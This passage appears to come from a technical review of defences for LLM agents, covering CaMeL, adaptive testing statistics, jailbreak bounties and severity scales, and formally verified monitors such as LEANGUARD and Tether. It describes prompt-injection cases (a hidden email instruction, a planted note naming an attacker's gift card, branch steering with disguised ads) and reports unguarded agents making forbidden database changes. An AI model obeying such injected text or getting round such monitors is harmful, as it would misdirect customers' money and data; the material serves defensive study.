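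Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to find the latest email from a courier and send the courier the delivery address for order 112. A planning model receives only this request and writes a short program, here in simplified form:

```
mail      = find_latest_email(sender="courier")
recipient = quarantined_model(mail, "Which address should we reply to?")
send_email(to=recipient, body=order_112.delivery_address)
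```

An interpreter then runs the program. When it reaches the second line, it passes the email to a quarantined model, which can return a value but cannot call tools. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole customer list, the agent doesn't forward it, because the program has no such step and the planning model never reads the email. Rewording this kind of attack doesn't help, just as a customer's wording doesn't affect a code rule that checks only the payment record.

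The attacker can still influence the value that the quarantined model returns, and might get it to return a false reply address. *CaMeLoT* explains that, to deal with this, CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it, and passes these labels on to anything it calculates from the value. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs policies written as ordinary Python functions. A policy could allow customer addresses to go only to recipients on the shop's list of couriers, and otherwise block the email or ask the manager.

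Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, examined the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file that a normal plan for the user's task would never include, so writing the plan first should be enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the steps the attacker needed, so stopping the attack depended on policies that control the data.

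In one task, a user asks the CaMeL agent to follow the instructions in a file. With the policies switched off, the planning model twice wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file asked for, which gave the attacker back the control that CaMeL was designed to remove.

### What CaMeL achieves and costs

With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that Garby and colleagues completed. But some tasks require data flows that a secure policy forbids, and CaMeL finished only 18 of 48 harmless task runs (37.5%), about half as many as without the policies. Similar policies in another system, TypeGuard, reduced completed Slack tasks from 15 to 8 out of 21. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

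Bhagwatkar and colleagues give published figures for CaMeL on all of AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Its attack success rate was zero, and it completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 83.0% for an undefended agent in their own runs. It also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. On the banking and Slack tests, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds, compared with 3,348 for their firewall. The firewall also had an attack success rate of zero on these attacks and let the agent finish more tasks, so it looks like the better choice on a fixed benchmark. Only the adaptive tests show what benefit CaMeL's extra tokens and time might bring.

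*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models become better at planning and writing code. Better planning should help with tasks that fail because the model wrote an incorrect program, but it won't help with tasks that the policies rule out.

An agent that operates a computer through its screen can't know what will appear, which makes planning in advance harder. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with branches for every situation it could anticipate, such as a cookie notice or a browser that was already open. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines in AgentDojo. This approach used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

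The paper reports that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when it had five attempts at each task and needed only one to succeed. With a single attempt, it kept 28%. Performance depended mostly on the quality of the planning model, and the comparison used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old, so current models may do considerably better.

### What can still go wrong

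An attacker who can't add steps to a program may still influence which of its steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They disguised advertisements so that the model reading the screen mistook them for something the program was written to look for. The agent then clicked through to the attacker's site, even though the program ran exactly as written. The team tried two defenses, comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and checking with a second model, but attacks got past both. CaMeL's usual policies help little here because they depend on knowing what a tool does, and a click at a given screen position could do anything.

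Many ordinary requests also require the agent to act on what it reads. If a manager asks an agent to pay whatever an attached invoice says, a false invoice can change the payment without adding a step. Garby and colleagues built their own agent on similar principles and let it mark some untrusted data as trusted when a task required it. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task that told the agent to pay as a file instructed. When the researchers removed the ability to mark data as trusted, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks of this kind.

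CaMeL handles this by asking the user. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that attackers can deceive the user and that repeated requests wear the user down. The objection is serious because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected so few dangerous commands. The paper also notes that CaMeL does not try to prevent harm done by text alone. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, which a manager may then act on.

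Secrets can also leak through the interpreter. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the step that changes it runs. If a secret causes the program to skip that step, the unchanged variable can reveal the secret without being labelled. Programs that retry after a blocked action can also leak, since each block may reveal a little more. Both are flaws in tracking rather than judgement. Garby and colleagues designed their system to rule out the first kind of leak.

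Partial copies of CaMeL may not provide the same protection. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that run shell commands. The control fixed a policy from the user's request and checked each command against it, but left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. It did not clearly reduce successful attacks. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptation, which is appropriate because the missing parts keep untrusted text away from the planner.

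Wang and colleagues point out that CaMeL relies on a trustworthy user request and correctly written policies. As with Progent, a shop with dishonest customers would still have to write its refund rule into those policies.

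## How can generalisation be tested, and how much can a test show?

A single failure proves that a check can fail, but a test with no failures gives only an upper limit on how often the check fails on inputs that arise the same way as those in the test. Attackers choose their inputs, so a test reveals more about attacks when the testers can choose theirs too.

### From held-out cases to paid attackers

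The weakest design uses a random held-out sample. A shop could take 2,000 past refund conversations, tune its model judge on a random half and test it on the rest. The result would show whether the judge had merely fitted the cases used to tune it. But both halves come from the same customers, products and months, so if the shop had never offered store credit, the test couldn't show how the judge would handle it.

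A held-out sample also becomes less reliable when developers reuse it to choose between versions of a check. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 100 violations. Each version misses 5% of violations in the long run, and their errors are independent. There is a 53% chance that at least one version will catch 99 or more of the 100. If the developer picks that version and reports its score, the shop will expect a miss rate of at most 1%, when the long-run rate is still 5%.

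Testers can make a test harder by holding out a whole kind of case, such as every attack that uses a certain disguise or every policy from a certain source. The AdaGuard judge lost accuracy on another group's policies, which a random sample of its own cases could not have revealed. But the test covers only the kinds of case the testers thought to hold out, so a classifier that handles new disguises may still fail on agent records.

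Testers can also check that the verdict stays the same after changes that should not affect it, such as translating a request, rewording the policy or adding an unrelated document. They can run this test on real traffic because they don't need to know the right answer. They also need to repeat some inputs unchanged, because a model judge may give different verdicts on the same input. A judge that blocks everything would pass, so it makes sense to add changes that should reverse the verdict, such as deleting the rule that a case breaks. For a code rule that ignores wording, changing the data reveals more. A tester could remove the payment method from the order, or split the payment between two cards.

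Fixed attack sets let developers compare versions of a check and notice when a patch reintroduces an old vulnerability. They measure protection against people who copy known attacks, and they become outdated quickly. The sanitiser had a perfect AgentDojo score until researchers tried newer attack templates.

An adaptive search that succeeds shows that the check can be broken, but if it fails, the check may be strong or the search may have been poor. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that such searches may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input. A useful report therefore states what the attacker knew and how many attempts it made, since 10,000 failed attempts are much stronger evidence than ten.

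Paid human attackers can invent kinds of attack that no automated search includes, and they also find weaknesses outside the check itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists software bugs among the effective jailbreaks Anthropic found during development and red teaming, and warns that developers who rely only on synthetic tests may overfit to them. Anthropic's bounties paid up to $35,000, with a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer. Participants may stop when the reward no longer seems worth the work, so whether a bounty turns up a jailbreak depends partly on how much it pays.

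For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This cost is easier than a percentage to compare with a real attacker's budget, but it can fall suddenly if somebody publishes a cheaper method.

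A shop that can run all of these tests still needs the random sample of ordinary traffic, because only that sample shows how often the check is wrong about ordinary customers.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose each trial has the same chance p of a failure, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

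p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If customers made 20,000 forbidden refund requests a year, that rate would mean up to 60 wrongful refunds. The shop would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to lower the upper limit to 0.01%.

Medical researchers face the same problem when a small trial finds no side effects. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula above for independent patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a test of an agent, especially if another model labels the failures.

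A small failure rate matters more when an attacker can try repeatedly. Over k independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 1,000, this comes to about 63%. The same check would have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 test trials without a failure.

### Why attackers break both calculations

The 3/n bound applies to future inputs only if they come from the same source as the test inputs. If one wording in 10,000 always gets past the shop's judge, testers who draw 1,000 wordings at random have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. Their 0.3% bound would be correct for the average failure rate, but an attacker who knew the wording could succeed every time.

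The 63% can be too high or too low. Suppose the 0.1% failure rate comes from a mistake in the record of one product in 1,000, and the agent approves every improper refund for that product but no other improper refunds. A customer who tries 1,000 times with one randomly chosen product has a 0.1% chance of success, because the attempts all succeed or fail together. A customer who tries each product once is certain to succeed.

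Correlation also makes a test smaller than it looks. Imagine 1,000 attacks that consist of five basic attacks, each reworded 200 times. A check that stops one version will probably stop many of the others. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for such groups:

effective n = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

Here g is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. With g = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 attacks give about as much information as ten independent ones. Ten trials with no failures would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%.

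For a code rule, repeating the same call on the same database adds no information. For a model judge, repetition shows how often the verdict on that input varies, but even 1,000 repetitions don't test how the judge handles other inputs.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Comparisons between checks need the same caution. In Anthropic's bounties, attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the rebuilt first-generation classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier.

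Suppose both systems were in fact equally vulnerable, and every query had the same small, independent chance of producing a vulnerability. The exchange classifier received 226 of every 921 queries, so each of the 15 discoveries would have a 24.5% chance of being one of its own. The chance that it would have two or fewer is

P(X ≤ 2) = 0.755¹⁵ + 15(0.245)(0.755)¹⁴ + 105(0.245)²(0.755)¹³ ≈ 0.25

If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would therefore occur about one time in four. A 95% interval for the exchange classifier's vulnerability rate runs from about one-twentieth of the old system's rate to about twice it. If Anthropic had collected four times as many queries at the same two vulnerability rates, the one-in-four chance would have fallen to about one in 40.

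The independence assumption is doubtful. An attacker may send thousands of related queries to develop one attack, and a skilled participant may find several attacks. This clustering makes lopsided results more common, so one in four is probably an underestimate. The totals also depend on whom Anthropic counted. It included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, because others might have been using the free access for something else.

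The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old system and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Anthropic doubts that this mattered much, since its earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions in enough detail to count, after an average of 27 hours' work by the attackers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. This also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to break, though one attack is very little evidence about how long that takes.

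The exchange classifier receives both the request and the answer, which removes a known weakness. This is a better reason to prefer it than the bounty counts, which are consistent with an improvement but would not establish one alone.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test with no failures may still contain near misses. Jones and colleagues use these to predict failures that would appear only with many more queries. For each query, they estimate the chance p that the model will produce the forbidden behaviour. Then they convert it into a score that spreads out very small probabilities:

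ψ = −log(−log p)

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score of at least ψ. If the highest scores follow a common pattern from extreme value theory, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The score at which the line reaches S = 1/n is their prediction for the most dangerous query among n. A developer could test 1,000 queries this way and estimate the highest score among 100,000.

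One test of this forecasting method used requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with queries generated by another model. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst probability 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were within that range 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

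Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method correctly predicted in three cases out of four whether the worst probability would exceed 50%.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. The method also needs probabilities between zero and one. It can extrapolate from a model judge that approves a bad refund once in 500 runs, but a code rule gives the same verdict every time, so there are no occasional failures to extrapolate from.

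### What statistical certificates assume

Unlike a forecast, which carries no guarantee, a statistical certificate provides a proven bound, but the proof covers only a stated source of randomness.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance that a model will give a harmful answer to a single fixed prompt. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, simple sampling with a two-sided 99% confidence interval gives an upper bound of about 5.3/n. The lower bound is then zero, which is of little use for rare harms.

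Searching the tree of possible answers, and steering the search towards harmful ones, can give a better lower bound. The bound is the sum of the probabilities that the original model assigns to the harmful answers found. This sum cannot exceed the true probability of harm, however badly the search worked. The bound needs no confidence level, but it depends on a classifier or person labelling the answers correctly. It can prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous, but not that the model is safe.

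*BEAVER* (2025) extends the guarantee from one prompt to many. It computes firm bounds for each of 300 independently drawn prompts per task, then uses them to estimate what share of the distribution is risky. In its privacy test, at least 42% of the adversarial contexts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

*Lumos* (2025) bounds the chance of a safe answer for individual prompts, each combined with 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks. For the small model Qwen3-4B, the certified chance was at least 75% on six of ten prompts and at most 21% on three others, a difference that an average over all ten would have hidden.

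*C-SafeGen* (2026) bounds the risk of a model together with its safety settings. It can also certify a set of settings while limiting the chance that any of them is certified wrongly. This helps when a developer tries 20 versions and keeps the one with the best score.

| Method | What it bounds or predicts | Inputs it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Nazeri and colleagues | Chance of a harmful answer to one prompt | One fixed prompt, with randomness only in the model's answers |
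| *Lumos* | Chance of a safe answer to one prompt | Jailbreaks sampled at random |
| *BEAVER* | Share of prompts that are risky | Prompts drawn independently from a stated distribution |
| *C-SafeGen* | Risk of unsafe output under given settings | Later cases comparable to the calibration cases, as conformal methods normally require |
| Jones and colleagues | Worst query among many (a forecast, with no guarantee) | Test and later queries from the same distribution |

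A shop could include jailbreaks in the distribution, and the certificate would then cover attacks of that kind. It would not cover an attacker who looks for inputs outside the distribution or keeps returning to the riskiest part of it. Readers therefore need to know where the prompts came from to interpret a claim such as "certified at 99% confidence".

### When the grader is wrong

Someone or something has to decide whether each test was a failure. Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of good results that it marks as failures. If the true failure rate is p, the test records a rate of

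sp + f(1 − p)

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly marks 1% of good results as failures, the recorded failure rate will be about 1.1%. More than nine in ten of the recorded failures will be grading mistakes. A person can find these mistakes by reviewing the recorded failures. Missed failures are harder to notice because people rarely review clean results. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 1,000 apparently clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, instead of 0.3%.

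In Anthropic's bounties, a language model writes a marking scheme for each question, using answers from an unguarded model. Other model calls then mark the attacker's answers, which count if they score at least half as much as an unguarded answer. This threshold treats all points as interchangeable, so an answer with the one crucial step and little else might fail, while a long answer without that step might pass.

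Scoring can also favour the defence. When Anthropic tested its probes on recorded attacks, it graded the complete answer but counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even though some harmful material might already have reached the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges that this scoring method may underestimate the attack success rate.

Comparing a grader's scores with human scores helps only if the sample is large enough. The grader in *GuardianAgentBench* matched human scores in 56 of 60 cases, but with a sample that small, its true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 2% to 16%. A grader built on the same model as the check being tested may also make the same mistakes. If both treat "fine, go ahead with the return" as consent to a new refund destination, the test will record the error as a success.

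For many business rules, the shop can avoid this problem by using the database to grade the agent. If money went to the wrong card, the payment record will show it. The shop needs a person or a model only to judge facts found solely in the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed.

### Benchmarks that the model has seen

Contamination may explain some of Qwen3Guard-8B's poor results on Young's new prompts, but those prompts may also have been harder.

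A model cannot have memorised tests written after its training finished, but its score may drop on them because they are harder than the old tests. Testers can check this by running both sets on an older model that could not have been trained on either. If the older model's score drops just as much, the new tests are probably harder. If only the newer model's score drops, it is more likely that its training data included the old tests.

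Keeping a test private also helps, but developers learn a little about it each time they see their results. When Anthropic changed some of its bounty questions, it gave the old ones to participants as practice. This made the new questions a fairer test of whether an attack worked generally, but the results could no longer be compared exactly with those from earlier rounds.

### What to report beside blocked attacks

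An attack can get past the check and still fail because the model refuses it, so Wang and colleagues report the attack success rate separately from the share of attacks that get past the check. A developer who reports only the success rate may credit the check with stopping attacks that the model refused. If the developer later switches to a model that refuses less often, that protection may disappear.

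Tests also need to report the false positive rate alongside both figures, and its practical effect depends on how rare violations are. Suppose one refund request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a check blocks 99% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the honest ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will block 99 fraudulent ones and 999 honest ones. About 10 of every 11 blocks will be mistakes, and the staff who review them may soon stop looking carefully.

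The 3/n bound works better for false positives than for attacks. Honest customers don't search for wordings that trigger a mistake, so a random sample of recent conversations is a reasonable guide to next week's. The sample should still include rare groups of customers, because a low average false-positive rate can hide the fact that a check blocks most requests in one language.

Testers also need to measure whether an agent finishes its task, both with and without an attack. Wang and colleagues add measures of delay and memory use, which affect whether a company will keep a check switched on. With these results, the shop can see what it gave up for a lower attack rate.

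### Grading failures by severity

A count of failures gives a leaked textbook fact the same weight as a working cyberattack. In June 2026, the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor.

In early July, Anthropic published a fuller draft of its common scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four properties and add the scores:

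- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. If it adds nothing, scoring stops at CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work and remains confidential can get zero.

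Assessors can raise the result, for example if the jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software or can't be fixed quickly, but they cannot lower it. This matters because adding the scores could give a modest total to a narrow technique that produces one disastrous result.

One of Anthropic's examples uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone knew of it would have been severe. The same jailbreak and output would now score CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two simpler examples. A public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks scores CJS-4, and a database attack copied from common tutorials scores CJS-0.

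The moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to one jailbreak, but it works less well as a measure of the industry's safety. If several companies release models with the same weakness, each can argue that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what the others already allow. Every score would then be lower, even though the public would be in greater danger than before.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws. It objects that the draft ignores what a particular model can access and do. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. This is a serious gap for agents, and the shop would have to assess for itself how much money an agent can move and whether anyone can get it back. The scale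 doesn't cover refund fraud in any case.

Resilient Cyber also questions whether the companies that build the models should own the scale that grades their failures. One reason for concern comes from Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. He reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that these developers listen to findings but dispute the severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have to say which of the four scores they disagreed about. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026), it covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. This keeps much of the draft's approach and leaves the industry in charge of the grading.

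## What can formal verification prove about an agent's rules?

Formal verification can prove that a monitor never lets through a tool call that breaks a formally written rule, whatever the customer types or the agent proposes. Unlike a test score, this guarantee covers the worst input as well as the average one. But it holds only if the monitor receives correct facts and checks every call. Even then, blocking a forbidden action may leave the customer's task unfinished.

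### Model, plan and monitor

A developer could try to prove something about the agent's model, about its plan, or about the monitor that checks its tool calls.

For the shop, a proof about the model would have to show that no conversation could lead it to propose a forbidden refund. The proof would have to account for billions of learned weights, and the developer would need a new one after every retraining. Statistical certificates for language models are much weaker, since they bound how often a model fails on prompts from a stated source.

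If an agent writes its plan as a small program with explicit steps and branches, a verifier can follow every branch before any tool runs. However, the agent may depart from the plan while carrying it out.

A proof about the monitor doesn't need to cover the model. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system that holds an agent to a contract even if the agent is malicious, and lists "a verification of the model" among the common misreadings of that system. With such a monitor, the shop can replace its model and keep the proof. This is the main reason most work on agents proves properties of plans and monitors. Dantas and colleagues consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, but note that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

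### Shields

The approach comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted an earlier idea of Bloem's and computed a shield from a safety specification and a rough model of the environment. A safety specification is a rule whose violations always show up within finitely many steps and cannot be undone later. One of their examples is a rule that the water in a tank must never fall below one litre. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe choice, and does not otherwise interfere. The guarantee holds from the start of training, when the learner still chooses badly.

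A shield also accounts for what could happen later, since a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment makes a move and the system replies. The shield keeps the system in states from which it has a safe reply to every possible future move. The model of the environment can be coarse, but it must allow for everything the real environment might do, or the shield may classify a dangerous state as safe.

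Monitors for tool-using agents usually check only whether the right things have already happened, which requires no model of how customers behave. As a result, they can allow a step that follows the rules but makes it impossible to complete the customer's request within them. Suppose the shop permits one exchange per order, and a customer who wants to exchange two items has named only the first. If the agent submits that exchange, the monitor allows it and then has to block the exchange for the second item.

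Ciliberto and colleagues restore some of the ability to look ahead by requiring the agent to send a machine-checkable proof with every tool call. The proof must show that the call will keep to the contract whatever result comes back. For example, an agent with a travel budget of €2,000 has to prove that a booking can't exceed the budget even after fees. The agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, but the monitor needs only a small program to check it.

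### An exchange under LEANGUARD

Sankar and colleagues wrote LEANGUARD in Lean 4, a language in which a developer can write both a program and machine-checked proofs about it. Their example is a retail exchange that leaves a price difference to settle. A planted note in a tool result claims that the customer has already approved the exchange and names the attacker's gift card. Without a guard, the agent bills the difference to that card and never asks the customer.

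With LEANGUARD, the proposed call goes to the monitor first. Trusted software called an adapter reads the order and the account from the database, and the monitor keeps its own journal of earlier events. Text in tool results never counts as evidence, so the note's claim of approval has no effect.

LEANGUARD then applies the shop's rules, which come in three kinds. A permit authorises a class of actions, and LEANGUARD denies any action that no permit covers. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the order belonging to the authenticated customer. A forbid blocks an action. A permit cannot override a forbid or a failed requirement.

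The exchange has a permit but fails two requirements, because the customer hasn't confirmed it and the gift card isn't on the account. LEANGUARD denies the call and returns the names of the failed rules with a hint to ask the customer. The agent asks, the customer confirms on a trusted screen, and the corrected call goes through. LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and the state of the database, and accepts it only once, so agreeing to one exchange doesn't authorise a different one.

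Some rules depend on what happened earlier, and for these LEANGUARD has three operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Possible use in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| PREVIOUS p | p held at the preceding relevant event | The last event on this order was a status check |
| ONCE p | p held at some earlier event | The customer has logged in |
| p SINCE q | p has held continuously since q happened | The customer has not withdrawn consent since giving it |

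A rule's author can limit an operator to a time window, or to events that involve the same customer, conversation or order. Part of a refund rule could then read:

ONCE(authenticated) ∧ (not withdrawn SINCE confirmed)

Missing data can cause a check to allow a call it should deny. Suppose a rule allows a refund only if the order has not already had one, and the refund record is missing. A program that treats missing data as "false" would allow the refund even if the order had already had one. LEANGUARD distinguishes an error from a false answer. Unlike the gates in *Reason Less, Verify More*, it denies the call if any relevant part of the rule produces an error.

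LEANGUARD also records each approved call before the tool runs, so two refunds proposed at the same time can't both use the same remaining allowance. If a call's outcome is unknown, the record stays, and the agent can't simply try again.

### Why the proof covers inputs nobody has seen

Let c be everything the decision depends on, which is the proposed call, the facts from the database and the history. LEANGUARD's admission rule is

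allow(c) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable forbid holds) ∧ (no evaluation error)

A program could implement this formula wrongly, for instance by mishandling a time window. Sankar and colleagues therefore defined the meaning of the policy language a second time, independently of the program, using a temporal logic library. They then proved that the program and the definition agree for every policy and every history. This implies their soundness theorem: any call that LEANGUARD allows satisfies the policy under the independent definition.

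A finite proof can cover histories of any length by induction. Take a simplified program for ONCE, which goes through the history from the newest event e back through the older events h:

once(p, empty history) = false

once(p, e followed by h) = p(e) or once(p, h)

We want to show that the program returns true exactly when p held at some event. An empty history has no events, so the program correctly returns false. Suppose the program returns the correct answer for h. Adding e changes the correct answer only if p holds at e and at no event in h, and the second line handles that case. The program is therefore correct for histories of one event, then two, and so on for any length. Lean checks arguments like this line by line.

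Testing can only bound the average of the miss probability m(x) over inputs like those in the test. If a miss means letting through a call that breaks the formal policy, then by the theorem m(x) is zero for every x, including adversarial inputs from an attacker who learns from every refusal.

A proof that a monitor is sound covers unseen inputs because it doesn't rely on new cases resembling earlier ones. But a sound monitor enforces a badly written rule as reliably as a good one.

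### Right facts, and no way around

The theorem concerns only the monitor's decision. To conclude that the agent can't make a forbidden change, Sankar and colleagues must also assume that the facts given to the monitor faithfully reflect the environment and that every consequential call passes through the monitor.

In the LEANGUARD experiments, the facts given to the rules were sometimes wrong. A separate model call replaced a real confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In one kind of error, the recorded approval left out the customer's payment limit. LEANGUARD then applied its rule correctly to a false fact, so the weakness was in the experiment rather than the logic.

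*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks from two benchmarks against rules written in temporal logic. It concludes that any rule that depends on history can be enforced only with trustworthy records of where data came from.

Some contracts treat a language model's judgments as facts. In Ciliberto and colleagues' travel example, the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and a language model assigns the rating from photos and reviews. The agent can't book a hotel with a recorded rating of 5, and requesting the rating again returns the same number. But if fake reviews led the model to rate a hotel 7 or higher, booking it would satisfy the contract, and the proof wouldn't prevent it.

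Sending every call through the monitor is fairly easy for an agent with a fixed list of tools, such as the 16 in the retail benchmark. It is much harder for an agent that runs shell commands, because one short command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers. LEANGUARD denies any call whose effects it can't determine. On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, it denied 5,792 calls for this reason, and almost half were general shell commands.

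*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) runs each such command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back its network requests and records its calls to the operating system. It applies the changes only if the policy allows all of them.

Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. Tether allows the report to be uploaded. If the agent then copies the inventory into the report, Tether marks the report as sensitive and denies the same upload command. Tether also treats any file a script writes as possibly containing data from every file the script read earlier. This is too strict in some cases, but it keeps Tether from missing flows between the files it tracks.

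On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes interactions with systems Tether doesn't trace, such as databases and background services, which it can only block entirely. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges. The 100% block rate therefore depends partly on how Sistla and colleagues defined the scope.

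Tether's guarantee also relies on the operating system, the network proxy and the software that translates low-level events into actions such as "copy" and "upload". Sistla and colleagues checked this translation by fuzzing (running it on many generated inputs), which can miss errors. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes between its theorems, which Lean can check, and whether the hooks in a deployed system catch every action, which Lean can't. *PerMIT* (2026) likewise warns that machine-checked statements about an agent's memory don't establish that the deployed software matches them.

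### What LEANGUARD changed

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models on 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Their policies contained 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Without LEANGUARD, agents made at least 33 forbidden database changes in 28 of the 1,390 runs. Most of these changes came too early, for instance before the agent had identified the customer, or didn't fit the current state of the order or account. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether customers had consented.

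With LEANGUARD, agents made no forbidden changes, and none of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped took effect. The absence of forbidden changes follows from the design, because LEANGUARD's own policy defines which changes are forbidden. The result shows that the software worked as proved, but it isn't independent evidence that the policy was right.

Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LEANGUARD only told the agent that the call had not run, and to 70.9% when it also named the failed rule and gave a hint. The smaller drop could be due to chance, but it combines a fall in retail from 73.9% to 66.0% with a rise of about 2.5 points in the other two domains. Four further runs of one model on a smaller set of tasks showed a similar pattern, with retail success falling from 86.9% to 75.0%.

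In retail, at least part of the loss may come from a rule that Sankar and colleagues made stricter than the benchmark's own policy. The rule allows only one modification per order and stopped 158 calls.

Under LEANGUARD, agents completed only 12.5% of the harmless tasks on DTap, where they had permission to read data but not to change it. A missing permission was the first obstacle in about 94% of the harmless tasks that agents completed only without LEANGUARD. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely require changes, agents' success rate on those tasks stayed at 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

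The 12.5% rate therefore reflects the limits of a read-only agent more than the limits of formal verification. The read-only restriction also helps keep the success rate of direct attacks down to 5.9%, because attackers could do more with an agent that had permission to make changes. Both rates exclude episodes that the benchmark couldn't score, about 10% of the unguarded runs and 14% of the guarded ones.

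Even a read-only agent can do harm through its answers. In DTap's customer-service and travel tasks, some attacks need only a harmful answer, such as a false statement of company policy or a request for passport details under a pretext. These attacks succeeded 41.0% of the time without LEANGUARD and 30.2% with it. Across all domains, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard, and the agent changed no data in any of them. In 158 of them, LEANGUARD had allowed no tool calls. The theorem held every time, but it doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

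Sankar and colleagues also had a language model judge whether the agents had broken the benchmark's written policy. The model flagged 9.7% of unguarded τ²-bench runs and 6.5% of runs with LEANGUARD and feedback. The researchers audited the 88 flagged runs in the guarded group and found errors on both sides.

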